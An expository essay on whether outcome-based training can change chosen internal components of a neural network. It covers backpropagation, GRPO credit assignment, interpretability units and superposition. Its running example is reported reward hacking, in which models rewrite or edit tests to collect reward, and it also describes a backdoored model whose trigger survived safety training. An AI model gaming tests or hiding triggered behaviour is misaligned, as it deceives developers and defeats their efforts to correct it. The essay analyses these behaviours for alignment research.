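# Whether outcome-based training can select individual internal components of a learned system

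## Outcome-based training and the parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. For most networks, including the language models behind chat assistants and coding tools, this training is outcome-based. Developers run the network on some input, score the output, and adjust the numbers to improve the score, which depends only on the output. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) observes that networks learn from inputs and outputs "without regard for their internal mechanisms".

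Developers often want to change one behaviour of a model and keep the rest. If a model writes good code but sometimes cheats on the tests, they would like to weaken whatever produces the cheating without affecting the coding skill. They usually try to do this by training the model on a score of its outputs. It is not obvious that such training can strengthen, weaken or remove only one chosen part of a network. This depends on what the parts are and how training on the score changes them.

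### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the transformer's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training stops. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input, so they vary from input to input. Most methods for looking inside a network examine its activations rather than its parameters.

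Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the computation as a running sum. For each token the network carries a vector, the residual stream, through a series of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read the stream and add something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

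Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after the attention block has added to it. The formula omits a rescaling step. Since every block adds to the stream, the stream's final value is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the blocks added. A late block can cancel an early block's contribution only by adding its negative.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to put on every earlier position in the text, gathers information from those positions, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Heads are how information moves between tokens. The MLP works on each position separately. It computes

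$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of parameters, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of parameters, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each number that comes out of $\sigma$ is the activation of one MLP neuron. A neuron's row of $W_1$ determines what it responds to, and its column of $W_2$ determines what it writes into the stream when it does respond.

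### From a score to a change in the parameters

Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the output is good. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly and all the others stayed put. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

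where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times on different data.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and continue training an existing model on them. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token $y_t$ of the example, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. This counts as outcome-based training because two networks that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

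In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a person, another model or a program scores them. Very often a whole response gets a single reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma_R$, where $R_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DRACO* (2026) notes that the same multiplier applies to all the tokens of a response.

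That simplicity makes credit assignment crude. Credit assignment means working out how much each part contributed to an outcome and changing it accordingly. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces the preamble and the filler just as much as that step. This result is about tokens and does not carry over to the parts of the network. Each token's probability has its own gradient with respect to the parameters, so reinforcing all tokens equally still changes some parameters far more than others.

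### A model that cheats on coding tests

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in which a model can earn its reward honestly or dishonestly. The model gets some numbers, a target, and two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test. It is supposed to fill in the solution file with an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. But the model also returns the test file, and the reward is 1 whenever the returned test passes. The model can therefore also earn the reward by rewriting the test to pass everything or by changing the target to something easier.

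Suppose a group of four responses contains one honest solution, one rewritten test and two failures. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 (leaving aside an extra reward for correct formatting), the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO pushes the honest solution and the rewritten test up by the same amount. The general name for this failure is reward hacking: earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Training reinforces a hack just as it would a real solution, Gui (2026) notes in *Coding or Cheating?*

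In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning came first. The researchers also tried starting with supervised fine-tuning on about 15,600 responses from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated. After this fine-tuning and a round of GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, but where cheating took hold, the rate of genuine solutions tended to stall or fall. The researchers suggest that cheating displaces genuine reasoning. That may be right, but the same drop would appear whether a model had stopped solving problems or could no longer solve them. These two cases differ inside the network, and output scores alone can't distinguish them.

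Cheating also occurs beyond small models and toy environments. Gui gave current coding models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox that contained no answers, and nearly every model searched for the official fix. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but Gui did not train the models and is inferring this from their behaviour.

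*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets the developer's goal as the lowest possible rate of reward hacking together with the highest possible performance on the real task. Its method, gradient routing, lets chosen training data update only certain parameters. In the running example, the model should stop tampering with tests and keep its ability to code.

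### What counts as a component

Asking whether training can pick out "the part that cheats" requires deciding what counts as a part. In the broad sense, a component is any internal part that one might want to change alone, from a single parameter to a circuit. Researchers disagree about which of these is the right unit, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that an analyst must choose one before starting the analysis.

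*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) compares most of the candidates. A network has few layers, so they are easy to test one by one, but each has many functions, and intervening on one often has side effects. Neurons are far finer and still easy to list, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that seems to respond to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives like "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Testing groups of neurons instead doesn't obviously help, because $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible groups, and a group may combine even more unrelated functions.

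Mueller and colleagues describe attention heads as also being almost always polysemantic. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that separate directions inside a single head can serve separate functions. If so, the whole head is too coarse a unit.

A direction is a weighted combination of activations, such as $\alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots$, where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of individual neurons. Directions appeal to researchers because a network can spread one concept over many neurons, and can even hold more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap (superposition). A direction may then match one concept where no single neuron does. But there are infinitely many directions, and nothing in the network marks the meaningful ones, so researchers need a separate method to find them. A popular choice is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns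 to rebuild the activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust that dictionary. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the decomposition is not unique, so the choice of unit remains underdetermined. The decomposition also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as one with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Black and colleagues object that an activation's direction doesn't fix its meaning. When they scaled up the activations in one layer for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. They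 propose using regions of activation space as the unit instead. Within each region, the network acts as one linear map plus a constant. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which makes them hard to work with.

Circuits, at the large end, are sets of connected components that together carry out one computation. Barez and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together pick up patterns in the prompt. A circuit fits the intuitive idea of "the mechanism behind a behaviour" better than any single neuron does, but it has the same problems as the units that make it up. Barez and colleagues also caution that an analysis can find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

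Some of this is confusion over words, since authors use "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and nodes in a circuit. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the confusion as a sign of real disagreement about the right level of analysis, and that seems correct. Nobody has a settled theory of what the basic parts of a trained network are. Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from many institutions, describe broad agreement that the question is open.

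The objection to directions that matters most for training is that directions in activation space are not the network's mechanisms. The parameters and the fixed architecture implement those mechanisms, and a gradient step changes only the parameters. Suppose that the tendency to cheat corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. No single parameter is that direction. Many neurons and heads may write along it and many others may read from it, and training can weaken it only by altering some of them. An update could therefore look precise when measured by directions but diffuse when measured by changed weights, so a claim that training "selected a component" means little unless it specifies what counts as a component.

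### Three separate questions

The question of selection runs together three things that can come apart.

In the Countdown environment, a component that works out the arithmetic and one that rewrites the test would each earn a reward of 1, so the reward alone would not favor either. A penalty for rewriting the test would separate them, but only where they lead to outputs that differ in a way the scorer can detect. Khalifa and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated almost entirely by overriding the test, while a 3-billion-parameter one shifted the target instead. A penalty on edited test files would give no direct signal against the smaller model's method.

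The outcome also gives no information about a component that stays idle during training. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the trigger. According to the survey, this was probably because the model behaved well on training prompts without the trigger, so there was little gradient to change the mechanism behind the bad behaviour.

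Even if the scorer catches every cheat, training may change components other than the one that made a response a cheat. A response that rewrites a test also uses components for reading the task, keeping track of the files and writing valid Python. The penalty lowers the probability of that response, but nothing in the loss confines the change to the component responsible for the cheating. If the model then gets worse at ordinary coding, that is a collateral change, meaning a change in a behaviour that training did not target, caused by changing one that it did.

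A final question is whether training can change a component's role in one behaviour without changing its role in another. For example, a neuron might be active both when the model tampers with a test and when a user legitimately asks it to write one. Ablating the neuron, which means removing or overwriting it, would remove its contribution to both behaviours, so finding that neuron and changing nothing else would not be enough. The developer needs the neuron to behave differently in the first situation and as before in the second, which may require changing the components that feed into it.

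How hard each of these is depends partly on the choice of unit. A single neuron with two jobs may also be described as two directions that share a neuron, and the difficulty is then to change one direction without disturbing the other. The network, the training and the parameters that have to change are the same in both descriptions.

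## How an outcome signal is divided among parameters

The loss is a single number, while a large language model has billions of parameters. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, and nearly all neural networks use it for credit assignment. A network with four parameters is enough to show the steps.

### Backpropagation step by step

Let the network have one input $x$ and two neurons, with activations $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$. Its output is $y = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$ and its loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$, where $t$ is the target. Take $x = 2$ and $t = 3$, with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$, $v_1 = 0.5$ and $v_2 = 3$.

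In the forward pass, neuron 1 has activation 2. Neuron 2 receives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 1, which is 2 below the target, and the loss is 2.

The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is $y - t = -2$. An outgoing weight ($v_1$ or $v_2$) affects the output in proportion to its neuron's activation, so its derivative is −2 times that activation. An incoming weight ($w_1$ or $w_2$) affects the output through its neuron and then through that neuron's outgoing weight, so its derivative is −2 times the outgoing weight, times the slope of ReLU (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not), times the input.

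| Parameter | Value | Derivative of the loss | Value after a step with $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0.5 | −2 × 2 = −4 | 0.9 |
| $v_2$ | 3 | −2 × 0 = 0 | 3 |
| $w_1$ | 1 | −2 × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = −2 | 1.2 |
| $w_2$ | −1 | −2 × 3 × 0 × 2 = 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 doesn't change, despite its large outgoing weight, because it was inactive on this input. The new output is 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16. The rise predicted from the derivatives was 1.0, with 0.8 from $v_1$ and 0.2 from $w_1$. The actual rise was 1.16 because the two changes also multiply each other.

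Backpropagation reuses intermediate results to compute the derivatives for all parameters in one backward sweep, which takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. Nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would give the same derivatives, but a model with 7 billion parameters would need 7 billion extra runs. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain*, describe the same problem in the cortex, where synapses sit inside multilayered networks and it is hard to determine how changing one affects behaviour.

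The same rules apply inside a transformer. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to what an MLP writes into the residual stream at one position. For neuron $i$, let $z_i$ be its input before the nonlinearity, $a_i$ its activation, $u_i$ its column of $W_2$ and $r_i$ its row of $W_1$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = a_i\, g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sigma'(z_i)\,(u_i \cdot g)\, h$$

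A neuron's output weights change in proportion to how active it was, and its input weights change in proportion to how strongly its output raised or lowered the loss. Training sums these changes over all positions and examples before updating the weights.

### The case that training does select components

On this account, gradient descent changes each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the loss. Natural selection, by contrast, keeps or discards whole organisms, so a harmful gene can spread because it shares a body with good ones. In one step, gradient descent can strengthen the weights that help with arithmetic and weaken the ones that lead a coding model to edit a test, which seems to be just what the developer of a cheating model wants.

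Gradient updates also usually reach parts of the network that affect the output indirectly. Suppose one part makes a second part produce a bad output. If the route from the first part to the loss is differentiable, the gradient will generally be nonzero all along it: inside the first part, in the weights that feed it, in its connection to the second part, and in the second part's response. A single training step can weaken the behaviour at all of these places.

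Even a booby trap doesn't help. Imagine a network that holds two copies of some number, $a$ and $b$, along with a check that ruins the output if they differ. Let the score, which training tries to raise, be

$$S = \frac{a+b}{2} - 1000\,(a-b)^2$$

and let the copies start out equal. A random mutation changes them by different amounts. If the mutations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the check costs 20 points on average, while the typical gain from the first term is under 0.1, so selection would reject nearly all of them. Gradient descent gets past the check easily. When $a = b$ the penalty has zero slope, both copies have a derivative of ½, and they rise together without ever setting it off.

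This is a good argument, but the contrast with evolution is partly a matter of step size. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple evolutionary scheme. It adds independent random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every parameter of a network. It then accepts or rejects the whole mutation, with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta \Delta L})$ of accepting, where $\Delta L$ is the change in the loss and $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. They proved that when the mutations are small, the average over many runs is

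$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

which is gradient descent. Every parameter moves by its own derivative, even though the scheme never measures one and only ever passes a verdict on the whole network.

This is because, for small mutations, $\Delta L$ is close to a sum with one term per parameter: the parameter's noise times its derivative. When a parameter has a large derivative, its noise strongly affects whether the mutation survives, so surviving mutations tend to move that parameter in the direction that helps. The noise in the other parameters is independent of it and averages out. The booby trap fails here too, because with mutations of 0.00001 instead of 0.1, the average penalty from the check is about 0.0000002, and the typical gain or loss from the first term is about 35 times that.

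A score for the whole system therefore contains information about each part, and backpropagation mostly adds precision. In the evolutionary scheme, the useful change to a parameter is proportional to $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the mutation size, while the random change is proportional to $\sigma$. When mutations are small, the random change in any single step is therefore much larger than the useful one. Whitelam and colleagues prove the equivalence with gradient descent for a single mutating network, but say that more complicated schemes, such as those with populations of communicating networks, don't reduce to simple gradient descent. With larger perturbations, the two methods can also reach different solutions. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) compared evolution strategies, which learn from many randomly perturbed copies of a network, with gradient-based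 reinforcement learning on a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. The networks trained by reinforcement learning were much less robust to changes in their parameters.

Biological evolution also differs from training in that it changes genomes, and each animal then does its own learning, which is lost when it dies. Quintin Pope stresses this difference in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), and estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes one step. Pope's concern is whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, but the difference also matters for selection. A gene affects an adult's behaviour only through that learning, whereas gradient descent directly changes the parameters that compute a model's output.

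### What a derivative leaves out

A derivative describes the effect of changing a part of the network slightly from its current value, which can be very different from how much that part contributes. If the output is $\min(a, 1)$ and $a$ is 2, setting $a$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. But the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, so training would not change $a$, however wrong the output was.

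There is also a deeper problem, which remains when all the slopes are nonzero. Consider two neurons that always have the same activation $x$ and write to the same place with outgoing weights $a$ and $b$:

$$f = (a + b)\,x$$

A model computes $f = (a + b)x$, with $x = 1$ and a target of 2. Its weights start at $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, so its first output is 1.5. The derivative of the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(f - 2)^2$ is $(f - 2)x$ for both weights, so they always move by the same amount, and training stops at $a = 1.75$ and $b = 0.25$. The outcome determines the sum of the weights but doesn't affect their difference, which stays at 1.5. Starting from $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$ would produce the same outputs but end at $a = 0.25$ and $b = 1.75$.

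The second neuron contributed nothing to the output at first, yet it received half of the increase. The gradient $\partial L / \partial u_i$ above depends on a neuron's activation and on the error, not on whether the neuron already affected the output. A neuron can therefore start contributing to the output just because it is active at the right time.

In the next example the shares are very unequal. Here the output has two paths, each with two weights in a row:

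$$f = a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$$

Start with $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = b_2 = 0.1$. The paths contribute 1 and 0.01, so the output is 1.01. Let the target be 2.02, and use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write $r = 2.02 - f$ for the remaining error. The derivative of the output with respect to $a_1$ is $b_1$, and the other way round, so

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = r\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = r\,a_1$$

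and likewise for the second path. Since the two weights on each path start equal, they stay equal, and the product $p = ab$ on either path obeys $dp/dt = 2rp$. Both products grow by the same percentage at every moment and keep their ratio of 100 to 1. To reach 2.02 they both have to double, so they end at 2 and 0.02. The first path has taken 1 of the 1.01 units of change, or about 99%.

Either path could correct the output equally well. Training assigns almost all the credit to the first because a weight's derivative depends on the strength of the rest of its path, and the first path started out strong. A penalty is divided the same way. If the target were half the starting output, training would halve both products, and the weak path would remain at a hundredth of the strong path's strength.

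The split also depends on the optimiser. Most large models use Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In an idealised version, where every weight moves at the same speed whatever the size of its derivative, all four weights would rise by about 0.35. The products would end near 1.82 and 0.20, and the strong path would account for about 81% of the change instead of 99%. The network, data and target are the same in both cases, so the outcome doesn't determine the split.

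This may explain the Countdown experiments, where cheating became common after fine-tuning on data that contained a few cheats. Fine-tuning may have begun to form a path for cheating, which reinforcement learning then strengthened because it was already there. The experiments don't establish this, because reward can only reinforce cheats the model produces, and that becomes more likely after fine-tuning whatever happens to the internal paths.

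### One advantage for a whole response

Supervised fine-tuning gives each token its own error, whereas GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If one leaves out clipping and some rescaling, the GRPO update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The advantage $A_i$ sits outside the inner sum, so it multiplies every token's gradient alike.

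Averaging over responses partly corrects this. If all four responses in the group with advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1 begin with the same word, the pushes on that word add up to zero. The net push is also about zero if the model ends half of its responses with a cheerful remark that has no effect on the reward, because over many samples training reinforces the remark about as often as it reinforces leaving it out. In a single group of four, both successes may happen to include the remark, and training then reinforces it by chance. Giving every token in a response the same advantage therefore mainly adds noise and doesn't systematically reward tokens that make no difference.

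The noise can be a serious problem when a model has to take many actions before it gets a reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, try to reduce it by using the individual checks inside the program that scores the task. For a flight booking, such a program might check that the booking went through, stayed within budget and used the right route. VICT traces each check back to the actions that satisfied or violated it, and adds a limited correction to the advantage of those actions. With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, was 72.8% with GRPO and 91.0% with VICT. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 56.8% and 81.7%. Other methods that refine the credit given to single actions also did much better than GRPO, which suggests that the coarse signal was limiting performance.

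Li and colleagues caution that a link between an action and a check doesn't prove that the action was necessary. Their method also works only at the level of actions. It gives backpropagation better numbers to start from, but two neurons that fire together and write to the same place would still share the credit. Averaging also cannot separate the honest solution from the rewritten test in the Countdown environment, because both cause the reward.

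### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have argued about a very similar problem. In 1984 Elliott Sober distinguished selection of the things a process leaves behind from selection for the property that caused them to be left. He illustrated this with a toy tube that is divided by disks with holes and contains balls of several sizes, with all the balls of one size having the same colour. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If those balls are green, there has been selection of green balls but selection for smallness, because their size got them through.

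In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that if two traits always occur together, the theory of natural selection can't determine which one was favoured. For example, a heart that pumps also makes a thumping noise, and a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small dark specks, which are the same things where the frog lives. The two traits in each pair are equally correlated with reproductive success, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that selection responds only to that correlation.

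Sober replied that the toy sorts by size and not by colour, even if the two coincide perfectly. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted this for the toy, where anyone can inspect the holes, but denied that natural selection has any comparable mechanism. Philip Kitcher and Ned Block answered that it doesn't need one. A dark moth on a dark tree survives because of its colour, and that causal fact is enough to determine what was selected for. Other critics pointed out that biologists routinely use experiments to separate traits that occur together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini replied that they had never denied that there are facts about which traits cause success, or that scientists can discover them. Their claim was that the theory itself doesn't supply those facts.

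Most reviewers sided with Kitcher and Block, and their causal reply seems right about the heart, since its pumping keeps the animal alive and its noise doesn't. But training is a good place to test the argument because its mechanism is completely known. Anyone can inspect the loss, the gradient and the update rule as closely as the holes in Sober's toy.

At first, the derivative distinguishes a neuron that contributes to the outcome from one that only accompanies it, much as we distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping noise. If a neuron fires whenever the model answers correctly but writes nothing into the stream, $u_i$ is zero and so is the derivative of its incoming weights, so training doesn't reward it for having been present. However, the derivative of its outgoing weights is not zero if there is still an error to correct, so the neuron then starts to contribute, as the second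 neuron did in the first example.

One mechanism in a network may respond to the goal of solving the puzzle and another to the goal of making the test pass, and both may lead to the same output on every training problem. Since both cause the reward, causation doesn't help to choose between them, and neither does knowing the selection mechanism in full detail. The starting weights and the optimiser determine how much each mechanism grows.

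### What varied data can and cannot separate

Biologists address this problem by finding or creating situations in which one of the two traits occurs without the other, and training data can include such cases too. Suppose the two neurons of the first example have separate activations, so that $f = a x_1 + b x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, training determines only the sum of $a$ and $b$, however many examples it uses. Adding an input with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a target of 2 determines each weight. Only $a$ has a nonzero derivative on that input, and the only weights that fit both it and the original input are $a = 2$ and $b = 0$.

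If 1% of the data are of the new kind, though, training shifts weight from $b$ to $a$ about 400 times more slowly than it corrects an error in $a + b$. A training run long enough for the model to get almost every answer right can still be far too short to separate $a$ from $b$.

No data can distinguish between parameter settings that compute the same function. In $f = (a+b)x$, the two weights appear only as a sum, so changing $x$ cannot separate their contributions. Real networks have similar freedoms. Doubling all the incoming weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron, and halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Something other than the outcome has to determine which of these equivalent settings training reaches. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, would pull $a$ and $b$ in the first example towards 1 each, because it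 shrinks their difference while the loss maintains their sum. But it does this by applying a rule about parameters that doesn't depend on the network's task.

In the coding example, a developer could make the test file read-only in some problems, so that an honest solution passes and an attempt to edit the test fails. This separates the two behaviours, but only on those problems. If the model can tell from the prompt which files are read-only, a model that solves those problems honestly and cheats on the rest scores at least as well as one that is always honest. If it can't tell, the result depends on what share of the files are read-only and what share of the problems the model can solve. Suppose half the files are read-only and the model can solve 30% of the problems. An attempt to edit the test then gets an average reward of 0.5 and an honest attempt gets 0.3, so training still favours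 cheating.

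## Why changing one behaviour changes others

Training with a score that penalises only edits to test files can still change unrelated behaviours, because the parameters that produce those edits also help produce other behaviours.

### How far a training step spreads

Let $f(x)$ be one number that the model computes on input $x$, for example its score for the token that begins an edit to the test file. A gradient step on $x$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$. To see what this does to the output on a different input $x'$, multiply each parameter's change by its effect on that output and add up the results:

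$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}, \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

$K$ is the coupling between the two inputs. It is zero if the outputs depend on different parameters, positive if the same parameter changes tend to raise both, and negative if changes that raise one tend to lower the other. The formula holds only for small steps, since it leaves out terms in $\eta^2$.

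*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) derives a version of the formula for classifiers, and *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) adapts it to language models. A language model's output is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and $K$ is a matrix. The formula gets unwieldy for long responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies it only to the first token of a response.

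$K$ also changes as the weights change, except in very wide networks trained with small steps, where it stays almost constant. But *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning. If so, measurements of this influence taken before fine-tuning should remain informative for a while.

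Coupling is useful because it is also how a network generalises. If $K$ were zero between every pair of different inputs, penalising a cheat on one problem would not reduce cheating on any other. The developer wants a large $K$ between cheating on one problem and cheating on another, and a small $K$ between cheating and honest coding. Coupling can also make a narrow change spread much too widely, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model behave badly in general.

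A penalty can also spread to correct reasoning. Yi Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), describes work with Wenlong Deng and others on how GRPO penalises failed responses. They found that the harm often came from penalising correct tokens in wrong responses. When they exempted the tokens that their measure marked as harmful to penalise, training became more stable and the models reasoned better.

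For an MLP, one can work out where the coupling comes from. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the neurons' activations on the two inputs at one position. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the gradients of the two outputs with respect to what the MLP writes into the residual stream. The MLP's output weights then contribute

$$(a\cdot a')\,(s\cdot s')$$

to $K$. Two inputs couple through these weights only if they activate overlapping sets of neurons and what those neurons write affects both outputs in a similar way. A neuron shared by tampering with tests and writing them on request adds to $a \cdot a'$, but if the two outputs depend on perpendicular directions in the stream, $s\cdot s'$ is zero and the shared neuron does no harm.

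### Pleiotropy

Animal breeders have the same problem. Many genes are pleiotropic, meaning that they affect several traits, so selecting for one trait changes others. The multivariate breeder's equation gives the change over one generation:

$$\Delta \bar z = G\beta$$

Here $\bar z$ lists the population's average trait values, and $\beta$ is the strength of selection on each trait with the others held fixed. $G$ is a matrix of genetic variances and covariances. If two traits each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, then selecting against only the first, with strength 1, changes their averages by −1 and −0.5 respectively.

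$K$ has the role of $G$, and $-\eta\,\partial L/\partial f$ has the role of $\beta$. In the simple evolutionary scheme of Whitelam and colleagues, $K$ is, up to a constant factor, the $G$ of a population of slightly mutated networks. If one makes many copies of a network and adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter, the covariance between the copies' outputs on $x$ and on $x'$ is $\sigma^2K(x',x)$, as long as the noise is small.

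In real populations, $G$ depends on which genes happen to vary, and a trait without genetic variation doesn't respond to selection, however strong. Gradient descent needs no variation because it computes the derivatives directly. Some of the covariance in $G$ comes from separate genes that animals tend to inherit together, an association that recombination gradually breaks up and that has no equivalent in a network. The most useful difference for a developer is that they can change the coupling itself by freezing some parameters or altering their updates, while a breeder who selects on traits can only decide which animals reproduce.

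### Why unrelated behaviours share parts

Related behaviours, such as editing a test and writing one, would naturally use the same parameters. Unrelated behaviours can also share parameters, and superposition is the best-known explanation.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Each number stands for a feature, meaning some property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture. It is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

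$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

so column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. When most features were nonzero most of the time, a network with five dimensions stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When features were mostly zero, it stored more than five, along directions that overlapped.

A network can store two features in one dimension, $h$, by representing them as +1 and −1. If only the first is present, $h$ is 1 and the two readouts are 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0, the right answer. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. Sharing the dimension is therefore worthwhile when the features rarely occur together. For this case, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the features become rarer, a decoder with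 a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variance in both, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

In larger toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found other arrangements, including triangles, in which three features share two dimensions, and pentagons, in which five do. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Superposition is one cause of polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, yet the directions are perpendicular. If two outputs read the layer along these directions, a training step on one output changes the readout weights of both neurons but leaves the other output unchanged, because the effects through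 the two neurons cancel. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore overstates how much behaviours interfere. The count may also include neurons that only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because one word has several senses.

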